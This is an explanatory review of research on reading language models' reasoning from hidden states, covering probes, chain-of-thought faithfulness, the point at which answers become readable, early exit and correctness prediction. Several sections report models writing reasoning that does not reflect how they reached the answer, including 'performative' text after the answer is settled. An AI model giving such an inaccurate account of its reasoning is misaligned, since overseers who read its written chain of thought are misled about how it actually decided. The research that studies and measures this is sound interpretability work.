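# Reading a language model's reasoning from its hidden states

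## What are hidden states, probes and functional signatures?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, the network runs a long series of calculations, which generate lists of numbers, called hidden states, that the user never sees. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save these hidden states as the text appears. Researchers study whether they can tell from the hidden states alone that a model has settled on an answer, is checking a step, or is heading for a mistake. This question has become more important because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may not accurately reflect how they reached the answer.

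### How a transformer leaves a record

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design built from a stack of similar layers. The network first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vector up through the stack. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for inspecting and altering models, write the update at layer l as two additions (leaving out a normalisation step):

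x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer is the hidden state for that layer and position. After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again at the next position.

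An attention mask in these models stops each position from drawing on later ones, so the hidden states at token 50 depend only on tokens 1 to 50 and don't change when token 51 is added. A researcher can therefore save the states during generation, or run the finished text through the same model afterwards and recover the same numbers, apart from rounding differences. If the states at token 50 allow a good forecast of token 500, the forecast can't be the result of information leaking in from the later text.

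Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token, or roughly 655,000 numbers per token in total. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used one layer of that model to flag conversations in which a reply could have serious consequences. They point out that getting these numbers takes no extra computation, since the model has to compute them anyway. But they are available only to whoever runs the model, and a customer who uses it through a chat window sees only the text.

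### Written reasoning and faithfulness

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Users can ask for one with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long one by default.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe step-by-step reasoning as sampling twice from the same model. Given a question x, the model first generates steps y_1 to y_T, each conditioned on x and the earlier steps. It then generates the answer, conditioned on x and all the steps. The written steps are therefore an input to the answer, along with the question and whatever the hidden states already contained before the first step. The answer may depend on all of the steps, a few of them, or hardly any.

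*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually uses. Nobody can observe those mechanisms directly, so researchers mostly detect unfaithfulness from the model's behaviour. They cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews these interventions. If an inserted mistake should change the answer but doesn't, the answer probably did not come from the written steps.

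There are reasons to expect a gap between a model's written reasoning and how it reaches its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a scratchpad that contains an error, written for a question so easy that the model can answer it without any working. Training for helpful and honest answers favours ignoring the scratchpad and answering correctly, but this is unfaithful because the answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the reward. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is correct, which tends to keep the text relevant and mostly true but does little to make the model write briefly or disclose an early conclusion.

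The gap varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones in one comparison, which used a single type of misleading hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found reasoning models more faithful, though not entirely so. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues for training models to be faithful because nothing guarantees that they will be. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) concludes that the chain often helps but is often an imperfect report of the reasoning. It proposes the hidden states as the default place to look for the reasoning, but only as a working hypothesis, which seems appropriate.

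### Probes

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The term comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image recognition and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

softmax(Wh + b)

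where W is a matrix with one row for each possible label and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts W and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. In a network called ResNet-50, the error rate of such probes at naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they tested. The deep layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels did, since each layer has only the previous one to work from. What improves is the form of the information. A probe measures how easily a very simple reader can get at a property, which is a narrower thing than whether the property is in there somewhere.

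Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes work on transformers because parts of the model, including the final scoring matrix, also read the residual stream by matrix multiplication. On this account, whatever those parts read must lie along consistent directions. When the researchers gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage instead, it learned modular division to about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its states reached only about 20%. Their theorem covers only features that a linear component can read out, so it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work for every property a researcher might choose.

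The difference-of-means probe needs even less machinery. The researcher averages the hidden states of the "yes" examples, averages those of the "no" examples, and subtracts:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

We score a new state h by computing w · (h − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. We read a positive score as "yes".

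Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, with a mean "yes" state of (2, 1) and a mean "no" state of (0, 1). The direction w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new state at (1.8, 0.5) lies (0.8, −0.5) from the midpoint, so its score is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.5) = 1.6, and the probe classifies it as "yes". The second number does not affect the score because its mean is the same in both groups. Cox and colleagues use a close variant that bases the score on the angle between the state and w.

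*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied this probe to true and false statements and explained why one might prefer it to a trained classifier. If another feature overlaps with the one of interest, training tilts the classifier's direction to cancel the overlap. This helps it sort the examples, but its direction no longer matches the feature's.

Both probes read one vector. A chain of thought has thousands of positions, and the telling one may be anywhere. The crudest remedies are to average the scores over all positions or to use only the last. An attention probe learns where to look. In the notation of McKenzie and colleagues, A is the table of hidden states with one row per token, and the probe computes

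softmax(Aθ_q) · Aθ_v

An attention probe uses one learned vector, θ_v, to score each position and another, θ_q, to weight it, then outputs the weighted sum of the scores. If three positions have scores of 0.2, 3.0 and −0.1 and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the probe returns 2.41. Plain averaging returns about 1.03, and a last-token probe returns −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

How much an attention probe helps depends on the property being probed. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict, from any point in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which of four options it would finally choose on a set of exam questions. A single-token linear probe reached 32% accuracy, barely above guessing, and an attention probe reached 88%. Because an attention probe is a more powerful learner, they also trained one on random labels. It reached only 28%, which suggests that the original attention probe used information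 already in the states. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations and found that attention had only a small advantage over simple averaging. In that task the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, and only the last-token probe did consistently badly.

### Scoring a probe and changing a state

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three positive cases score 2.1, 1.6 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.9 and −1.4, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations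 when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the others.

A probe only reads hidden states, but two other techniques alter them. One is steering, which adds a chosen vector during generation to see how the output changes: h' = h + αw, where α sets the strength. In the two-number example, subtracting w once moves the state from (1.8, 0.5) to (−0.2, 0.5) and its score from 1.6 to −2.4, a clear "no". Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so careful experiments repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.

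Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model no longer produced "Seattle". The researchers then restored the original hidden states one at a time to find which ones made the model produce "Seattle" again.

### Functional signatures

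A functional signature is a pattern in hidden states that marks what the model is doing, as opposed to what the text is about. Much of the older probing work looked for properties of the text. Anyone can tell by reading whether a text mentions Paris, but the words alone may not show whether the model is checking its result, because the same words can serve different functions. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether a person born in 2000 could legally vote in the United States in 2017. A line such as "2017 − 2000 = 17" might be the calculation that yields the person's age, or a check after the model has already arrived at "no".

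That makes functional signatures harder to study than content, because no one can look up the right label. Researchers use proxy labels instead, and the choice of proxy largely determines what kind of signature they can find. Four kinds appear repeatedly in the literature.

Boppana and colleagues try to identify the answer the model is settling on, so their label is the option it eventually picks, right or wrong. Work on the likelihood of being right uses correctness as the label. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses an artificial search task, linear probes for whether the final answer would be correct reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Work on the amount of internal change starts by measuring how the vectors move as the response goes on. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports a distinctive pattern of movement during successful reasoning,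 clearest in reasoning models and weaker on questions that mostly call for knowledge.

The most ambitious target for a probe is the kind of operation the model is performing. Ding and colleagues distinguish seven kinds. On the voting question, a model would bind the dates and the country, recall the age rule, combine the rule with the facts, compute the age, keep to the yes-or-no format, commit to "no", and verify that answer. In their account, the first five can overlap and come in any order, and a high probe score is evidence that an operation is present, not that the model has entered a new phase.

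A signature can be descriptive, predictive or causal. It is descriptive if hidden states differ on average between groups, for example between chains that end well and chains that end badly. It is predictive if a probe can classify new cases individually, which is harder because two groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily. It is causal if changing the pattern changes the model's later behavior.

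Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers often present evidence of association as evidence of causation. In their example, a probe can predict from the hidden states at some layer whether a model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable at that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because something earlier in the network could be driving both the states and the refusal. Testing whether the layer computes refusal requires an intervention, and even a successful one supports the claim only under the conditions tested.

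Directions that classify statements about equally well can differ in how much they affect the model's output. *The Geometry of Truth* compared directions from trained classifiers and from differences of means that were about equally accurate at telling true statements from false. In one experiment on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, steering false statements along the difference-of-means direction moved the model's verdict 77% of the way to the one it gave for true statements, while the classifier's direction moved it 13% of the way. The two directions had nearly equal effects in the 70-billion-parameter version.

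*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read from the hidden states whether a digit in an arithmetic problem was about to receive a carry. But steering along the probe's direction shifted the model towards the answer with the carry reversed no more than steering along random directions did. The paper cautions that the model may well use the carry, just not through that one direction.

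## Can the final answer be read before the model writes it?

A probe's prediction of a model's final answer is among the easiest to check, because the model eventually writes the answer down. A researcher can predict the answer from the hidden states up to any point in a chain of thought, then compare the prediction with what the model goes on to write. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments the answer was readable before the reasoning had started, while in others it was readable only a few tokens before it appeared. Much of the difference depends on whether a question calls for recall or calculation, and some of it comes from the probes themselves.

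### Hidden states against the written text

Boppana and colleagues ran two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux has several thousand exam questions from 57 subjects, and many of the questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

Three methods predicted the model's eventual choice at each point in a chain of thought. An attention probe read the hidden states up to that point. Forced answering cut the chain there and inserted text that ended the reasoning and began the answer, so the model had to pick a letter immediately. A text monitor, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, read only the words written so far and named the option they indicated, or returned "N/A" if they indicated none.

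On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the eventual choice well from the beginning, while the monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three had low accuracy at first and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer has become readable, though they say they aren't accusing models of deception.

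To measure this, they divided each chain into twenty equal stretches and compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose from one stretch to the next. If new text helps both equally, the difference is zero. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it averaged 0.435 and 0.227, so by this measure that model's reasoning was not fully genuine even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

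The monitor's caution may explain part of the gap on easy questions. It was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A monitor allowed to solve the questions would presumably have predicted the model's choice earlier, at least on easy ones. But the same monitor read both sets of questions, so its caution can't explain why DeepSeek-R1's gap almost vanished on one of them.

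Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on MMLU-Redux and applied it unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy averaged 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B. A probe that transfers badly could also make a model seem to reach its answer later than it did. However, forced answering, which needs no training, showed the same contrast between the two datasets.

The probe results depend on attention, since linear probes that read a single token barely beat guessing on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux chains. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a forum post, reports a similar failure with Gemma-3-27B on harder exam questions cut down to two options. Single-token probes for the correct option stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260. The answer doesn't seem to be in every token's hidden state, so the failure of a single-token probe is weak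 evidence that the earlier states lack it.

The final answer became readable later in the reasoning of smaller models. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the best probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a small model may have to reason through questions that a large model can answer from memory.

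Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". DeepSeek-R1 made these remarks less often in chains where the answer was readable throughout, which suggests they are not pure habit. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish. Those chains had 0.020 such remarks per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Within a chain, though, the remarks did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift, but it did not on GPQA-Diamond, and the pattern depended on how many steps after a shift the researchers counted.

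A model can still change its answer after the probe has predicted one with 90% confidence. One question was about what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe first predicted option B, which matches Python 2's behaviour, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

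### Finding the sentence where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to locate the exact sentence at which a model's answer becomes stable. They used three mid-sized reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025) and a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Their procedure begins with forced answers and brings in a probe only at the end:

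1. Let the model write its whole chain, and split the chain into n sentences.
2. Cut the chain after each sentence in turn, mark the reasoning as finished, and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the answer the model gives and the probability p_i of that answer's first token, which serves as the model's confidence after sentence i. The value p_0 is its confidence with no reasoning at all.
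4. Compute the change each sentence brings, Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1). The sentence with the largest increase is the commitment boundary.
5. Set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after all of it, τ = p_0 + ½(p_n − p_0). A sentence at or below τ is a "no-guess". A sentence above it is a "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the model's eventual one, and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't.
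6. Train a probe to recognise these three stages from hidden states.

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 before it reasons and then 0.25, 0.60, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of five sentences. The largest increase, from 0.30 to 0.90, comes with the fourth sentence, so the boundary is there. Confidence after the second sentence is 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.56. If the forced answer at that point was 12 and the eventual answer is 15, the second sentence is a mid-guess, meaning the model would have answered 12 with some confidence had it stopped there.

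Every chain has a largest increase, so the definition guarantees a boundary even if nothing abrupt happens. In gpt-oss-20b, however, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest over 3,119 chains, which is evidence of an abrupt change. After the boundary, confidence stayed above τ in all the chains examined.

The position of the boundary varied mostly with the model family. In gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the boundary often came after only 13–23% of the chain's tokens, depending on the question set. In gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43–68%. The text after the boundary still looked like active reasoning, with sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before it. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

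These results cover only selected chains. The researchers discarded any chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and any in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped chains in which two different answers began with the same token, because p_i does not distinguish between them. These choices make the boundary easier to measure, but they remove the cases in which an answer is available from the start.

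To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME chains by small random amounts and made the model answer again. They either kept the whole chain and altered only numbers after the boundary, or cut the chain off at the boundary and altered numbers before it. When they altered 20% of the numbers, 95% of answers survived changes after the boundary and 61% survived changes before it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 72% and 27%.

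The early part of the chain probably matters more, but the two conditions differ in more than which part was damaged. The shortened chain also lacks the later sentences, where the model might have repeated the correct numbers or caught the error. A cleaner test would keep the whole chain in both conditions. The 72% is also hard to reconcile with the word "epiphenomenal". Altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model was still using that text when it answered.

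Text before the boundary often contained real changes of direction. gpt-oss-20b's mathematics chains averaged 688 tokens when they contained at least one mid-guess and 306 when they contained none. When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to pass through the same mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Random wavering would be unlikely to produce this much overlap.

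Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tested whether a probe could find the boundary in a single pass. The probe read the hidden states at the end of each sentence and of a limited number of preceding sentences, and was trained on half of the MATH-500 chains. The researchers counted the boundary as found if the probe predicted a final-guess for two sentences in a row, at or shortly after the boundary. It found the boundary in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's test chains and 98% of Qwen3-14B's. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it found only 62% on MATH-500 but, oddly, 98–99% on the three question sets it was not trained on. The probe rarely identified the exact sentence. For Qwen3-14B, it did so in 4% of the MATH-500 chains.

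### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that early commitment depends on how hard the task is. Scalena and colleagues dispute this and report that model family has the stronger effect, but the two groups measured different things. Boppana and colleagues compared how well a probe and a reader of the text could predict the answer, while Scalena and colleagues measured how far into the chain of thought a forced answer stopped changing. If a model settled on its answer halfway through and stated it in the next sentence, the forced answer would stop changing early, but the reasoning would not be performative because a reader could predict the answer almost as soon as the probe could.

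The two studies' questions also cover different ranges of difficulty. Boppana and colleagues found a contrast between recall questions and hard multi-step ones. Scalena and colleagues used mostly hard questions and removed those that a model could answer without reasoning. Without easy questions, an effect of difficulty would be harder to detect, and differences between models would be more noticeable.

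Boppana and colleagues' own figures for GPQA-Diamond differ greatly between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that the choice of model matters. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may leave less text after the decision, because the model spends more of the chain choosing among candidate answers. Both the model and the difficulty of the task probably have an effect. To determine which has more, an experiment would need to test several model families on both easy and hard questions, without filtering the questions by whether reasoning helped.

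### Answers the model has to calculate

Symbolic arithmetic gives researchers tighter control, because they know which quantities a model needs and in what order. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" after three worked examples. The model then wrote out the steps B=5, A=1+5 and A=6, in that order. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, and looked for the earliest position at which some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

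Kudo, Aoki and colleagues drew different conclusions from this design in two versions of their paper. In the preprint, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B could read the value of B with 99.7% accuracy before the reasoning began, but the value of A with only 54.7%. They concluded that the model solved single-step sums in advance and multi-step ones during the chain of thought. In the published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), the accuracies before the reasoning were 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A, and they concluded that the model did all the necessary sums while writing.

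The likely reason is that they divided their data differently. In the published version, the probe's training and test sets had no sums in common. The preprint doesn't mention this precaution. If "2+3" occurs in both sets, a probe can learn to match hidden states that encode a 2, a plus sign and a 3 with the label 5, and so give the right answer even if the model hasn't added the numbers. When the test sums are new, the probe does well only if the model represents their results in a form shared with other sums.

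The change also reversed a secondary finding about problems that included a variable the answer didn't need. In the preprint, that variable's value was 99.1% readable before the reasoning began, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model calculated everything it could and then ignored what it didn't need. In the published version, the figure was 43.7%, and they suggested that the model might skip the unneeded calculation to save effort.

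Both versions used activation patching to check whether the states affected the answer. In the preprint, the researchers took hidden states from the end of the equation for B in one problem and copied them into another problem where B had a different value. When the model wrote its own reasoning, its final answer matched the copied value in all 2,000 tests. When the researchers made it continue from the original written steps, the copied states never affected the final answer. So the early states influenced the answer only by changing what the model wrote. The copied states also carried the changed number itself along with any sum computed from it, so the test could not show that the model had already done the addition.

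The experiments in the published version kept the written steps fixed. Patching states in the reasoning often changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer, while patching states in the problem statement had very little effect. The model depended mainly on the latest equation that gave the necessary information. Kudo and colleagues therefore call the written reasoning faithful, at least in their controlled setting, where the problems are short and artificial and the worked examples show the model exactly which steps to write.

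Results on other calculation tasks agree with the published version. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 12 tasks: Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks. To predict the final answer, their probe passed one hidden state at a time through a small trainable network and then through the model's own output matrix.

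In one task, parity, the models had to decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They counted through the sequence in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, and the answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path. Precise answers on such tasks became readable one or two steps before the end of the reasoning.

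The models did little better than chance on parity and the network task when they had to answer without reasoning, so there was no obvious early answer for the probe to miss. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe found a signal in the first few tokens, but predictions from it were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the signal as a rough impression of the answer and see no sign of a worked-out plan.

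They also tested how much of the upcoming text a probe could predict from the hidden states. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell after that. The total length of the reasoning was predictable for parity, but only because longer sequences take longer to count. In the network task, where input length gave no such clue, the predictions were poor.

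### An upcoming word can look like a decision

When a model weighs several options in writing, its hidden state just before it names one must carry the information needed to produce that name. If that option is also the final answer, a probe may appear to have detected a decision when it has only detected the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, built an experiment to distinguish the two.

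The researchers chose positions where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. The two targets always differ at these positions, so the second probe cannot get the final answer right by predicting the upcoming word.

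The main task was an artificial reasoning problem with several interchangeable candidates, and the researchers kept only chains that ended in the correct answer. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next candidate mentioned is always a wrong one here, so a probe could predict it 1/(K−1) of the time just by ruling out the correct answer. The researchers used this stricter baseline for mentions.

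In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention reached an accuracy of 0.966 against a baseline of 0.234. The probe for the final answer reached 0.221 against a baseline of 0.186. The difference between the two margins is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a smaller difference of 0.575. Han and colleagues also followed Qwen3.5-4B to the end of its reasoning. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, the probe predicted that answer no better than chance. Its accuracy was 0.393 four tokens before that point and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Testing the probe only near the end would have hidden its low accuracy earlier.

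To test whether the final-answer probe was too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the hidden states and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose from 0.221 without the signal to 0.249 with the signal at a thirtieth of full strength, and to 0.317 at a tenth. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore have been very faint, though the model might encode its answer in a form that this probe cannot read.

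In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, close to the 0.3% with no replacement. At least on this task, the model could evidently be about to mention one candidate and still conclude with another.

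Han and colleagues then found the opposite in one case. They gave Qwen3-8B general-knowledge questions from MMLU with its reasoning mode on. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used an attention probe that could read the whole chain so far. They tested every position where the next option letter to appear differed from the final answer. Both the next letter and the final answer were readable, but the final answer was far more so. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, while the probe for the next letter beat its own baseline by 0.230.

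The result held up in several further checks. The final-answer probe was already 0.402 above its baseline before the model had written any option letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was following the model's choice and not just the correct answer. The two margins are hard to compare directly because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain while the next mention keeps changing, which makes the final answer an easier target for a probe that reads everything so far.

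The model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but their probes for the next mention failed to train on the artificial problems, so the cause of the reversal is still unknown. They also tried to reproduce early readability on MMLU-Redux with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, their probe scored barely above its baseline. The probe had access to only the latest 64 tokens, and Han and colleagues do not present the result as a refutation.

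The Qwen3-8B experiment mostly supports Boppana and colleagues' results on recall questions, since the answer was readable there well before the model named it. Results from probes placed close to where a model names its options are more doubtful unless the researchers also test for the next mention. This objection doesn't directly affect Scalena and colleagues' boundary, because they located it with forced answers, but forced answers may have a related weakness. If a model has just written "= 12" and has to answer at once, it may give 12 because that is the most recent result. This is plausible because Kudo and colleagues found that models lean on the latest relevant equation.

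*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses a stricter standard for commitment, which requires the forced answer (the one the model would give if stopped) to be correct at the current point and at every later one. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, the models usually met this standard only near the end of the chain of thought. The paper recommends comparing a probe's reading with the forced answer, checking that this answer persists, and intervening on the hidden states. Cox and colleagues intervened by steering answers that were readable before the reasoning began.

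### Stopping the model early

If the answer is readable halfway through, the rest of the reasoning may be wasted computation. In early exit, a program monitors the probe's output during generation and stops the model once that output passes a threshold. Boppana and colleagues stopped at 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Scalena and colleagues waited until the probe had output a final-guess for a set number of sentences in a row, then made the model answer.

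| Work | Model and questions | Stopping rule | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 95% confidence | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 95% confidence | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 95% confidence | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 95% confidence | 26.1% | 98.2% |
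| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 1 sentence | 39% | 89% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 5 sentences | 26% | 98% |

Both papers report larger savings than these, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and up to 55% in Scalena and colleagues' tests. The 55% came from Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, but the probe fired before the boundary in 16% of those chains. In tests on gpt-oss-20b, using the probe preserved more accuracy than cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length, which suggests that the probe responds to the individual chain. Savings on unfamiliar questions were uneven. On logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

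Early exit also tests the readings without requiring a definition of "decision". If accuracy does not drop when the reasoning is cut short, the model did not need the remaining text to get those answers right. Scalena and colleagues point out that the text may still have served another purpose, such as preparing the model for a follow-up question. They also warn against relying on the method in medical or legal work, because an average can hide individual answers that got worse.

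Xu and colleagues made the decision even earlier, after the model had written five tokens of reasoning. If the probe's prediction was concentrated enough, they skipped the rest. This let Qwen3-32B answer 16.2% of common-sense questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions without a full chain of reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. On parity, where the model has to count, the prediction was never concentrated enough to skip the reasoning.

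## Can hidden states show whether the reasoning will be right?

A probe can predict which answer a model will give without showing whether that answer is correct, as in Han and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B. To look for errors, researchers train the probe to predict correctness instead. Such probes often score well, but simpler predictors can too, because hard questions produce more errors, fragmentary responses are often wrong, and the model's output probabilities carry some information about its accuracy. Much of the recent work is therefore about what the hidden states add to information available without them.

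### How researchers define and score correctness

A long chain of thought often contains several attempts at an answer, and the model may keep reasoning after a correct one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. They used five models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles.

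They split each chain where a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each piece, if there was one, and compared it with the true answer. The probe read e, the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece, and computed the probability that the answer was correct:

p = σ(ReLU(eW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. In many cases the probe worked just as well without the middle layer, as an ordinary linear probe.

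For the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.67 on the logic puzzles to 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The highest AUROC was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 were correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers. This error was below 0.1 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

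The probes worked on problems similar to those they were trained on, but not reliably on different ones. A probe trained on MATH reached 0.83 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, slightly better than a probe trained on GSM8K itself. A probe trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, had also found that probes for truthfulness generalise between tasks that need the same skill, but not across all tasks.

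Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an attempt would succeed before it was finished. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt and about 69% halfway through, compared with a peak of 79%. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's attempts on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about 77% accurate. AUROC is a better guide here because always guessing the more common label doesn't raise it.

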